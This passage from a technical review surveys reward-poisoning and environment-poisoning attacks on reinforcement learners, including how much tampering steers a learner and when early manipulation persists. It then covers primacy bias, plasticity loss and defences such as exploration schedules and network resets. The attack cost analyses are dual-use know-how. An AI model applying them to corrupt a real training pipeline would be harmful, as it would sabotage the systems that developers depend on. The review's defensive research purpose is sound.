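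Suppose the reward is reversed on the learner's first visit to the goal worth 1. The value of the last step to that goal then drops from 0 to −0.125. Taking the same step once more and receiving the true reward would raise its value to about 0.016, enough to make it attractive again, but a learner that seldom explores may not take that step for a very long time. The finding that low exploration protects a learner therefore does not carry over to early manipulation, and after the manipulation ends, low exploration is more likely to harm the learner.

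Majadas and colleagues also ran attacks from the first episode on learners whose ε fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes. With attack probabilities below 0.3, the learner finished with paths only a few steps longer than the best. At 0.3 and 0.4, its policy got worse once ε had fallen a long way, and at 0.5 and above, its policy was poor throughout training. They conclude that a decaying schedule is more robust than a fixed one, but the comparison is not entirely fair because a learner stops losing time to random moves once its ε reaches zero.

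These attacks continued past the early episodes, but the schedule for ε gives some idea of what would have happened if they had stopped sooner. ε averages 0.9 over the first 1,000 episodes, so false values have little influence on where the learner goes. If the attacker left then, the learner would have 4,000 episodes, with an average ε of 0.4, to correct those values. If the attacker left at episode 4,900, ε would already be down to 0.02. The same number of reversed rewards could be harmless or do permanent damage, depending on how much exploration remained. An engineer watching the scores might also miss the damage at first, because random moves dominate the learner's behaviour until late in training.

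### An attacker with a limited allowance

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, capped the total number of training steps on which the attacker could alter the reward. The attacker did not know the learning algorithm or how the task worked. They tested this on four simple control tasks and four simulated robots, with six deep learning algorithms.

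Altering rewards at random moments had little effect, because on average it adds the same amount to every reward, which cannot change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length. Penalising particular actions had a much larger effect. The table gives scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot, trained with the algorithms SAC and TD3. Each figure is the score of the best policy found at any point in training, averaged over 10 runs. Without an attack, both algorithms reached about 3,500.

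| Share of steps the attacker could alter | SAC, random moments | SAC, chosen actions penalised | TD3, chosen actions penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,468 | 3,463 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 159 |
| 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 23 |

The attack needs so few alterations because the learner soon avoids the penalised actions, leaving the attacker nothing to alter. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on the MountainCar task, where the learner rarely took those actions after the first few rounds of training. However, one learner on a simulated moon landing largely withstood the attack.

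Penalising good actions did the most damage, as the two-route example suggests. A simulated swimmer trained with PPO averaged a reward of 30.07 over training without an attack, 14.75 when the attacker penalised arbitrary actions, and −2.16 when the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy. The last attack requires the attacker to have an expert policy in advance.

The robot that scored 55 either stopped triggering the attack or used up the attacker's allowance of 12,000 steps and then failed to recover on clean rewards. Xu and colleagues do not report which happened. In the first case, the attacker could still penalise any return to the avoided actions, whereas the second case would be entrenchment.

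A side test in the same paper comes closer to an early manipulation. The attacker reversed the sign of every reward until it had altered 1 per cent of training steps, the most it was allowed. The paper doesn't give the timing of the attack. If it began at the first step and ran without interruption, it ended after about 6,000 of 600,000 steps, and the other 99 per cent of training was clean. A separate limit on alterations per episode could have stretched it out somewhat.

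| Robot and algorithm | No attack | Every reward reversed until the allowance ran out | Rewards altered at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,157 | 3,482 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,521 | 3,355 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 7,463 | 6,622 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,603 | 7,694 |

One Hopper learner was unharmed and the other lost 10 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, both lost about 20 per cent, much more than losing 1 per cent of training should cause. This could be a lasting effect of the first few thousand rewards, especially if the replay buffer kept them to the end of the run, but I would not put much weight on it.

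Altering rewards at random moments lowered the HalfCheetah scores about as much as altering them early, or more, so the early timing may not have contributed to the drop. The paper doesn't report how much these scores varied between runs.

### What it costs to steer a learner

Theoretical work on reward poisoning mostly examines how much an attacker must alter the rewards to make a learner adopt a target policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) limits the size of each alteration to Δ and lets the attack continue indefinitely. Its running example is a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square.

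Altering every reward by Δ shifts an action value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), or 10Δ here. In the leftmost square, moving right is worth about 0.139 more than walking into the wall. To reverse that order, the attacker must close this gap, and raising one value while lowering the other closes at most 20Δ. So if Δ is below 0.0069, the attack must fail in the long run, under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge. If Δ is above 0.132, the attack can succeed. The proofs don't cover the range in between, but attacks with Δ = 0.1 worked in simulation.

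The attacker's knowledge affects how quickly the attack works. With Δ at 0.2, an attacker who followed fixed rules left the learner off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With Δ at 1, an attacker who could read the learner's table and adapt to it needed about 30 steps, and the best attack found needed 13. As the row grew from 3 squares to 12, the time needed grew exponentially for fixed rules and linearly for adaptive ones. An attacker with fixed rules has to wait for the learner to reach the right squares by chance, while an adaptive attacker can use rewards to lead it there.

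Zhang and colleagues never withdraw the attack, but their row of squares is small enough to calculate what would happen if they did. Their learner starts with values of zero, a learning rate of 0.9 and ε at 0.1. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the reward for the learner's first move right from the leftmost square and then leaves, that move has a value of −0.99, so the learner walks into the wall instead. Each collision gives a reward of −0.1, and after n collisions the value of walking into the wall is −1 + 0.91ⁿ. Even a purely greedy learner would therefore switch to moving right after 49 collisions. With ε at 0.1, the learner tries moving right after about 20 steps on average, and one try without the penalty raises that move's value to about −0.19, which is normally enough to undo the attack's effect.

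An attack that takes hold within a few steps can thus wear off within a few dozen. The penalty for each move contributes to the recovery by steadily lowering the learner's estimate of the bad action's value. In the grids of Majadas and colleagues, wandering carries no penalty, so a learner that has turned away from the goal has no such pressure to return.

In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can change both the rewards and where actions lead. To check that the target policy is the best one in the altered task, the attacker only has to compare it with policies that differ from it in a single state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means 30 comparisons instead of more than a million.

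If the attacker interferes only when the learner departs from the target policy, the average amount of interference per step falls towards zero. It falls faster when the learner has lower regret, so steering a more efficient learner takes less interference.

Changing where actions lead is worthwhile for an attacker when the possible next states differ greatly in value, but achieves nothing when they are all worth the same. Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attack on transitions alone is not always possible. They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, which excludes layouts like the combination lock, where an early manipulation would be hardest to undo.

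Limiting the range of rewards can prevent some attacks. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who may interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy. They prove that if all rewards, including altered ones, must lie between 0 and 1, some target policies cannot be imposed by changing only rewards, and some cannot be imposed by changing only actions.

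A two-step task shows why. The target policy's first action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to room X, where its second action gives another 0.1. The only other first action leads to room Y, where the target policy's action gives 0.9. The attacker can cut the reward for going to Y to 0, but a learner that goes there and then follows the target policy still receives 0.9 in total, compared with 0.2 for following the policy from the start. If the attacker instead replaces the other first action with the target action, both choices give a total of 0.2. An attacker who does both sends a learner that chooses the other action to X and reports a first reward of 0. That learner then receives at most 0.1 in total, less than the 0.2 it would get by choosing the target action. If rewards had no lower limit, changing the reward alone would be enough, for example by reporting −1 for going to Y.

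Rangi and colleagues prove that the combined attack works against any learner whose regret grows with √T over T episodes, and that the total corruption it needs also grows with √T. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No attack can succeed against all such learners with corruption that grows more slowly. Their proof uses BARBAR-RL, which is related to the BARBAR bandit algorithm and has regret at most of order √T + C² when the total corruption is C. This bound also covers an attacker who stops early, because the extra regret is limited once C stops growing, and the learner cannot stay on a clearly worse policy for ever. But that limit grows with the square of the corruption, and ordinary deep learners have no such guarantee.

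### A test for whether a task is attackable

The exact test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applies to linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, a list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each action in each state. The expected reward at step h of an episode, φ(s, a) · θₕ, and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of these numbers. Tabular tasks are a special case in which each action in each state has its own entry in the list.

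Let π† be the attacker's target policy. The test looks for altered reward weights θ†ₕ that make ε as large as possible under three conditions (this ε is a gap between values and has nothing to do with exploration):

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε, for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ

‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

The first two conditions must hold at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. Q† is the action values under the altered rewards. The first condition makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. The second leaves the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker alters nothing when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the altered weights. Maximizing ε under these conditions is a convex problem, which standard software can solve for a finite task. By the theorem, the task is attackable with that target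 if and only if the largest possible ε is above zero.

A positive gap ε limits how often the attacker must intervene, because each departure from the target policy lowers the learner's altered reward by at least ε. The number of departures is roughly at most the learner's regret divided by ε, so a smaller gap can require more interventions. With a regret of 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the attacker would have to intervene about 10,000 times at most, however many episodes that regret covers.

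The structure of a task can make some attacks impossible. Suppose a single decision has three settings, low, middle and high, whose rewards lie on a straight line at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the low setting can leave its reward at 0.2 and lower the other two to 0.1 and 0, which makes the gap positive. Tilting the line can't make the learner prefer the middle setting, because a straight line is never highest in the middle.

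The attacker could ignore the line and report rewards of 0 for both ends. But LSVI-UCB, a standard learner for such tasks, fits a line to the rewards and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Its estimate for the middle is the average of its estimates for the two ends, and its bonus for the middle is no larger than the average of its bonuses for the ends. So whatever the attacker reports, the learner rates at least one end at least as high as the middle. It resists the attack without any special defence because its model cannot represent a preference for the middle over both ends.

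This resistance is specific to the target policy. An attacker who fails to teach the middle setting can still easily teach the low one, which is worse for the learner. Calling a task robust without naming the target would be misleading.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theorem on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to find an approximate linear description of each and applied the test to that. The target policies made the runner go backwards, the car climb the wrong hill and the pendulum stay at 90 degrees. Training runs vary randomly, so the same task could be classified as attackable in one run and resistant in another. The researchers collected 100 descriptions for each classification and attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

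| Task | Predicted attackable: alterations tapered off | Predicted attackable: learner adopted the target | Predicted resistant: alterations did not taper off | Predicted resistant: learner did not adopt the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test's predictions were good but not perfect, and its verdicts of resistance were less reliable than its verdicts of vulnerability. The same task can receive both verdicts, so the result depends more on the learned representation than on the robot or the car. The researchers warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original task.

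They also designed an attack for an attacker who does not know the task in advance. It spends about √T episodes steering the learner while gathering data, then switches to a fixed penalty for straying from the target policy. Under further conditions on the learner and the states it visits, the total amount of tampering grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Although this attack has a distinct early phase, the penalty remains in force until the last episode.

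A positive gap therefore shows that an attacker can hold a learner on a bad policy with little tampering, but not that the learner would stay there once the attacker stops. LSVI-UCB keeps the altered rewards in the data it fits its line to. How long it avoids the better settings after the attack ends depends on how soon its uncertainty bonus makes it try them again, as with the upper-confidence-bound learner that would not have retried the better arm until round 11 billion.

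## Experiments on neural networks harmed by their own early data

A learner with a table of estimates and a constant learning rate can learn from good data no matter what happened earlier in training. A neural network may not be able to, because all its estimates depend on the same weights, and earlier training affects how easily those weights can change. For example, many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If early training pushes a unit to output zero for every input, the error signal no longer reaches its incoming weights, and the unit keeps outputting zero. A network with many such units may learn little even from excellent data.

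### Too many updates on too few samples

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of primacy bias to the field. The researchers trained SAC on quadruped-run, a task that rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running. SAC uses a critic network to estimate action values and an actor network that learns to choose actions with high estimated values. By default, it updates both networks once per robot step.

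In one experiment, the learner collected 100 data points and then updated its networks 100,000 times on only those points before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions. This is closer to a test of entrenchment than the attack experiments are, because the interference ended after 100 steps and a full run of ordinary training followed. However, the researchers changed the number of updates and left the starting states, layout, rewards and observations alone.

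They also trained a learner with nine updates per step. It performed poorly, so they gave its replay buffer to a learner with newly initialised networks. Over 10 runs, the new learner improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failed learner had therefore collected adequate data but could not learn from them. In another task, swinging up a pole, a learner made no progress even though about 2 per cent of its stored episodes reached the goal.

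These results place the fault in the old network but don't identify it, because replacing that network would remove overfitted weights, absurd value estimates and inactive units alike. The new learner also began with a large and varied buffer, so it never trained intensively on a few samples.

Nikishin and colleagues concede that no practical program would update a network so often on so little data. Suppose each update uses 256 transitions drawn at random from everything collected so far. In a normal run of a million steps, the learner would draw the transition from step 100 roughly 256 × ln(1,000,000/100) ≈ 2,400 times. The priming adds another 256,000 draws for each of the first 100 transitions.

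Milder forms of the problem can still occur in practice. In the same normal run, the learner draws a transition from the halfway point only about 180 times, so it practises on its earliest experience about 13 times as much. To get more learning from each sample, designers often increase the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, which multiplies the practice on every sample. Early overfitting also harmed language models in similar tests, including one in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) that repeated the priming experiment.

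### Runaway value estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) argue that overfitting is the wrong explanation for much of this damage. They repeated the priming experiment on an easier task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The learner collected 1,000 random samples and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them, with five random seeds for each setting. The more updates it made, the longer it usually took to start learning afterwards.

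The critic's value estimates grew far too large even for the samples it was trained on, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so no discounted return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The growth comes from how the critic learns. As in Q-learning, the target for a stored action includes the discounted value of an action in the next state, here the one the actor would now choose. If the data contain no example of that action, its value is a guess. Raising the estimate for the stored action also changes the guess, because both depend on the same weights. In a simplified case, if raising the estimate by 1 raises the guess by more than 1/γ, or about 1.01, the target rises by more than the estimate does and the gap between them widens. Normally the learner would try the overrated action and find it worse than expected,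 but during priming it collects no new data, so nothing corrects the guess.

To test this explanation, Hussing and colleagues pushed the actor towards actions that were already in the buffer. The estimates still grew, but much less. They also rescaled the output of the critic's last hidden layer to a fixed length, so that only the final layer sets the size of the estimates. The estimates then stayed reasonable through 100,000 priming updates, and the learner began to improve as soon as normal training started. Heavy training on a few samples therefore does not explain the damage alone, because this learner had trained on the same samples just as often.

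Once a critic's values are far too high, they can take a long time to fall. SAC computes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the critic, which typically moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards the critic at each update. If every value is too high by the same amount, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the new targets are too high by 99 per cent of that amount. Even a critic that fits its targets perfectly therefore removes only 0.5 per cent of 1 per cent of the error per update. At that rate, reducing an overestimate from 100,000 to 1 takes about 230,000 updates. This fits an example from Nikishin and colleagues, in which inflated values had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps.

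Hussing and colleagues found that learners could recover from priming, though slowly, whereas Nikishin and colleagues saw no recovery in almost a million steps. The two groups used different tasks, and the learner in Hussing's finger task had ten times as many samples. Even on that task, some learners got stuck. Their value estimates fell suddenly from very high to very low, and the critic's hidden layer began to represent different situations in nearly the same way. Only some of these networks recovered when new data contradicted their estimates.

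Values can also diverge later in training. When Hussing and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with 32 updates per step, the values diverged at different points throughout training, depending on the seed. They suspect the cause is that the data cover too little of the task, rather than that the data come early. If so, confining a learner to a few starting states could make divergence more likely by narrowing its data, though they did not test this. Rescaling also didn't fix everything, since reinitialising the networks still improved results at 32 updates per step.

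### Measuring a network's ability to learn

The remaining explanation is plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to fit new data. It overlaps with runaway values, because training on very large targets can itself reduce plasticity. Researchers can measure plasticity by giving the network a small test task and recording how much of its error it removes:

P = [L(θ) − L(θ_T)] / L(θ)

Here θ is the network's weights, L is its error on the test task, and θ_T is the weights after T training steps on that task. A score of 1 means the network removed all the error, and 0 means it made no progress.

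In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) test a network's plasticity by training it to produce shifted versions of its own current outputs. They shift each output by the sine of a random angle. The average squared shift is 0.5, so every network starts with about the same error, whatever it has already learned. A network that cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

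Many studies use measurements that are easier to make but can mislead, such as the share of units that are active or the rank of the hidden layer's outputs (the number of independent directions in which they vary). In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) define plasticity with the same kind of ratio and prove that a network can have a nearly perfect rank but be unable to learn a given task. In their example, the rank is 998 for 1,000 inputs because the hidden layer does not respond to two of them. If a new task requires different outputs for just those two, training makes no progress. The example is deliberately artificial, but it suggests that an early manipulation could leave a network scoring well on the usual measures and still unable to learn about one neglected part of its task.

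Inactive units are also a poor warning sign for runaway value estimates. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) carried out 612 training runs on simulated robots with unusually wide networks. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units were nearly inactive, but the learner kept improving for 60,000 steps. On the two-legged Walker2d, 31 of 64 runs with identical settings had diverged by step 80,000. The growth of value estimates up to step 15,000 predicted fairly well which runs would diverge soonest, and on the four-legged Ant it predicted the order almost perfectly. The share of inactive units predicted the order no better than chance.

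The study's title overstates its evidence. Bu and colleagues stopped each run once its error or values passed a threshold, so they could not observe whether it would have recovered. One of the HalfCheetah runs with inactive units continued to 200,000 steps and ended below half its best score. Divergence also depended on network size. At 16 updates per step, all 10 Walker2d runs with wide networks diverged, but none of the 24 runs with standard networks did within 40,000 steps.

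Learners that work from camera images can lose plasticity early and not recover it. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, to keep the critic's units active, and switched it on or off partway through training. Learners that had augmentation early could do without it later, but those that first received it too late did not regain the lost plasticity. This is direct evidence that timing matters, although the experiment varied a treatment that helps the learner and did not corrupt its data.

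### Noisy observations and actions

Bordne and Biedenkapp tested SAC on three simulated tasks (quadruped-run, humanoid-walk and the easier walker-run). They added random noise either to the learner's observations, with a standard deviation of up to 0.05, or to its actions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3. The two noise levels are not directly comparable because the simulated body absorbs some of the action noise.

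The experiments compared plain SAC with three modified versions. The first used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to keep them in a steady range. The second reinitialised all the networks every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffer. The third combined both changes. Each version trained for a million steps with five random seeds at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, and the comparisons of final scores use each version's best ratio.

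Noise that averages to zero should largely cancel out over a long run if the learner weights every sample equally. A learner with a primacy bias would overweight the errors in its first samples, so Bordne and Biedenkapp predicted that resets would help more as the noise increased. Resets helped under both observation and action noise, but their advantage over plain SAC grew only with observation noise. Higher replay ratios did not generally make learners more sensitive to noise, which counts against a simple overfitting explanation.

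They tracked plasticity during training on the two harder tasks, with the strongest observation noise and four updates per step. Plasticity fell most sharply very early, and noise made the loss worse. It fell again after each reset, but by less each time. The network's age cannot explain the smaller drops, because a reset network is as new as the original. A likelier reason is that the first network trained on a few samples from an untrained policy, while later ones started with hundreds of thousands of samples in the buffer. The new learner that succeeded with a failed learner's buffer had the same advantage.

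On quadruped-run, the strongest observation noise also made plain SAC's value estimates diverge, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity loss and overfitting tended to lower performance gradually, whereas divergence ruined it. They conclude that in noisy tasks, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early samples. The evidence for this is narrow, since nothing comparable happened on humanoid-walk, where none of the modified versions outperformed plain SAC at the highest observation noise. Something else must have limited all the versions on that task.

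In the quadruped runs, most learners that ended no better than random had also lost almost all their plasticity. Low plasticity could have prevented learning, but failed learning could also have reduced plasticity, or runaway value estimates could have caused both. Bordne and Biedenkapp think that noise and plasticity loss reinforce each other, but they did not test the mechanism directly.

The pattern reversed on walker-run, where observation noise left networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise made the task a little harder and kept the learner from settling too early on simple behaviour. However, the more plastic networks ended with slightly lower scores, and neither resets nor layer normalisation improved the final scores.

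Combining the two remedies was often worse than using one. Resets alone beat resets with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise, although the combination did better under action noise. Layer normalisation mainly prevented values from diverging and still allowed some plasticity loss. When the two were combined, plasticity kept dropping after each reset, whereas with resets alone there was eventually almost no loss between resets. In Bu and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, layer normalisation prevented divergence in all 32 runs, but where neither version diverged, the normalised learner's score was only about a third of the plain learner's.

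The noise in Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments continued until the end of training, so the experiments show how learners cope with persistently poor data. They don't test whether learners recover once the data improve.

### Temporary damage in image classifiers

A damaged reinforcement learner also collects worse data, so it is hard to separate the harm to its network from the effects of that data. Image classification avoids this problem because the researcher supplies all the data. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained networks to recognise objects in blurred images, then switched to sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes through the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images. Both had received the same amount of training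 on sharp images, so the comparison is a fair test of lasting harm.

The damage from blurred images depended on their timing as well as their duration. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was improving rapidly, and had little effect when it began later. Achille and colleagues call the vulnerable stage a critical learning period, by analogy with the early months when poor vision can permanently impair a kitten's sight.

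The lasting harm also depended on the kind of damage. Replacing the images with noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. Blurred images contain real information, but a network trained on them learns to ignore fine detail. Turning images upside down or swapping the class labels did no lasting harm. A network can correct for swapped labels by changing its last layer, without relearning visual features.

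Random labels are more harmful than swapped class names and, unlike them, force the network to memorise individual images. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) gave every training image a random wrong label and gradually corrected the labels over 1,000 epochs. After another 1,500 epochs on correct data, the network performed almost normally on its training images but still did clearly worse on new ones. Starting with a small part of the data had a similar effect. A reinforcement learner could likewise recover in the states it trains on and still do badly elsewhere, which a test restricted to familiar starting states would miss.

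Such effects can also occur in networks whose units can't go silent. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied networks whose units only add up weighted inputs. Two pathways contribute to the same output. If S is the strength of a feature in the data, and A and B are what the pathways have learned of it, each pathway changes in proportion to the remaining error, S − A − B. Blocking B early lets A learn the whole feature. Once A equals S, the error is zero and B has no reason to change, even after the block ends. The output is correct in this case, but they also found that training first on certain tasks could harm performance on a later one. The effects were stronger in deeper networks.

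Some of the damage that looked permanent came from the training schedule. Achille and colleagues mostly used a learning rate that shrank over time. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent per epoch. After 140 blurred epochs, the rate was about 0.0014, so the network had to correct its mistakes with steps about 70 times smaller than at the start. Returning the rate to 0.1 when the sharp images arrived almost closed the gap, and did so completely for networks that had started with only 1,000 clean images.

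A falling learning rate can therefore preserve early damage much as a falling ε does, by reducing the learner's ability to correct it. Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate, so the schedule is not the whole explanation. Pawlak suggests that a low constant rate can also trap a network, and found that networks recovered better when the rate was restarted at a larger value.

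Network size also affects how much early data matter. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained networks first on images with random labels, then on images with mostly correct ones. Small networks ended up much worse than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, while large ones were almost unaffected. The small networks reused many of the units that had been most active in the first phase. A large network can still be harmed, because the effect seems to depend on its size relative to the amount it has to learn. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found no critical period in language models under ordinary training.

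### Scarce data and chosen data

In most of these experiments, the early data were scarce, noisy or degraded throughout. No adversary chose them to teach a particular bad policy, so the results show how vulnerable a network can be but not how well an attacker could exploit it. An attacker might do more damage with the same number of samples. The blur experiments hint at this, since partly informative images did more lasting harm than meaningless ones.

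Early penalties are closer to what an attacker might choose. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) examines learners that are penalized for breaking safety rules before they have learned the task. The penalties discourage exploration and can make the learner too cautious, much as the early penalty on route B did. Resetting the network reduces the caution, but the learner then breaks the rules more often during training.

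Pawlak also damaged only some classes of images during the first phase. The resulting networks often mistook images from undamaged classes for members of the damaged ones, even when overall accuracy remained high. Raising the learning rate again repaired this selective damage less well than damage to the whole dataset. If reinforcement learners behave the same way, an attacker who corrupts early experience in only a few states could leave a fault that is harder to notice in the average score and harder to train away.

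## Tests of defences: exploration schedules, network resets and filtering

A defence works only if it repairs whatever keeps the learner on its bad policy. Researchers have tested many defences, but mostly against attacks that continue throughout training or problems that arise without an attacker. We therefore mostly have to infer from the mechanism how well a defence would work against a manipulation that stops early.

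### How often a learner retries an abandoned action

In the two-route example, route A is worth 0.5 and route B is worth 1, but an early penalty has pushed the estimate for B down to 0. An ε-greedy learner then tries B with probability ε/2 in each episode. The table compares three exploration schedules that all have ε at 0.1 when the manipulation ends. After n further episodes, ε is still 0.1 under the first schedule, 10/(100 + n) under the second, which eventually falls as 1/n, and 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ under the third. At first, ε falls by about 1 per cent per episode under both the second and third schedules.

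| Expected retries of route B | ε fixed at 0.1 | ε = 10/(100 + n) | ε = 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 episodes | 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| First 1,000 | 50 | 12 | 5 |
| First 10,000 | 500 | 23 | 5 |
| First 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 46 | 5 |

The learner needs seven visits to B before it rates B above A. This takes about 140 episodes with ε fixed and about 300 with the 1/n schedule. With the exponential schedule, the learner has slightly less than a one in four chance of ever making seven visits.

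Under the first two schedules, the expected number of retries grows without limit. Because the random choices in different episodes are independent, the learner is then certain to keep retrying B for as long as training lasts. Under the exponential schedule, the expected number of retries after episode 500 is 0.03, so a learner that still avoids B by then has a 97 per cent chance of never trying it again.

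This guarantee covers only a single choice. If the better option requires two exploratory moves in the same episode, the probability of making both is (ε/2)², which falls as 1/n² under the 1/n schedule. The expected number of successful tries over unlimited training is then 0.25, compared with 0.13 for the exponential schedule. In the five-cell corridor, where the learner must step right five times in a row, the expected number under the 1/n schedule is less than 0.00001. A fixed ε still guarantees eventual success there, but it takes 3.2 million episodes on average.

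Designers can restore the guarantee by counting visits to each state separately and lowering ε in a state only as the learner visits it, so that exploration stays high in rarely visited states. The number of steps from cell 1 to cell 2 then grows without limit, as does the number from cell 2 to cell 3, and so on down the corridor. But visits to each cell grow only with the logarithm of visits to the cell before it. Roughly, a million visits to cell 1 produce 46 exploratory steps into cell 2, two into cell 3 and a one in ten chance of a step into cell 4.

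The learner also loses reward by exploring more. Once it prefers B, every random visit to A reduces its reward by 0.5. Over a million episodes, these losses total about 25,000 with ε fixed, 23 with the 1/n schedule and 2.5 with the exponential one. Exploration can also increase the damage while an attack is running, as it did in the grids of Majadas and colleagues. Natural policy gradient learners need even more exploration than the 1/n schedule provides, according to the condition that Chung and colleagues proved.

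Raising ε again once the manipulation has ended sacrifices less reward. Setting it to 0.1 for 200 episodes gives the learner ten expected retries of B and an 87 per cent chance of making at least seven. A learner already on the better route loses only about 5 units of reward. A designer who withdraws a bonus or widens the starting states knows when to raise ε, but the victim of a hidden attack does not.

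### Optimistic starting values and parameter noise

A learner can explore without random moves if its initial values are too high. Suppose the estimates for both routes start at 2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the learner always takes the higher-rated route. Every visit lowers the estimate for the chosen route, so the learner alternates between the two routes until it finds that B is better.

Optimistic values also force an early attacker to withhold more rewards, but they stop protecting the learner once its estimates have fallen far enough. If an attacker makes B return 0 from the start, the estimate for B after 13 visits is 0.508, still slightly above the true value of A. After about 50 visits to A, the learner tries B again. If the attacker has stopped by then, that visit returns 1 and the learner stays with B. If the attacker withholds this fourteenth reward too, the estimate for B falls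 to 0.458 and the learner never returns to it.

After the manipulation, the designer can make the learner optimistic again by raising its value estimates. If the estimates are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, adding 1 to both leaves A preferred but overrated. After seven visits, the estimate for A falls below 1 and the learner switches to B. This loses 3.5 units of reward, compared with about 66 if the learner relies on a fixed ε of 0.1. The designer has to know the scale of the rewards, since the learner would not switch if less than 0.5 were added. Optimism can also be very slow in large tasks, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid. In a neural network, updates in visited states can lower the estimates for untried actions before the learner has tested them.

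Another alternative to random moves is to add noise to the network's weights. *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) tested this with NoisyNet, a design in which training adjusts the size of the noise along with the weights. An attacker made tiny changes to the pixels of three Atari games during training. The scores of ordinary deep Q-networks fell in all three games. The scores of NoisyNet learners fell less, and hardly at all in Assault.

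The attacker in this experiment did not know the learner's weights, so it trained a copy of the network and calculated pixel changes that would mislead the copy. Behzadan and Munir suggest that NoisyNet's random weights make those changes less likely to mislead the real network. This protection would not help against a false reward or a narrow set of starting states, neither of which requires a copy. The attacks also began only after the learner's values had started to converge. NoisyNet does not guarantee that the learner keeps retrying abandoned actions, because training can shrink the noise.

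### Replacing the network and keeping the data

Network resets are a common remedy for a network damaged by its early training. They reinitialise some or all of its weights at intervals, while the learner keeps its replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues introduced the procedure in 2022 and applied it to three algorithms. For SPR, which plays Atari games, they reset the last of five layers every 20,000 steps. For SAC, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. For DrQ, which controls robots from camera images, they reset the last three of seven layers, also every 200,000 steps.

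The scores here are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. They compare each method at its own best settings. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with little training time, resets raised SPR's score from 0.380 to 0.478, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. On simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's score from 501 to 656 and DrQ's from 569 to 762.

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
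|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
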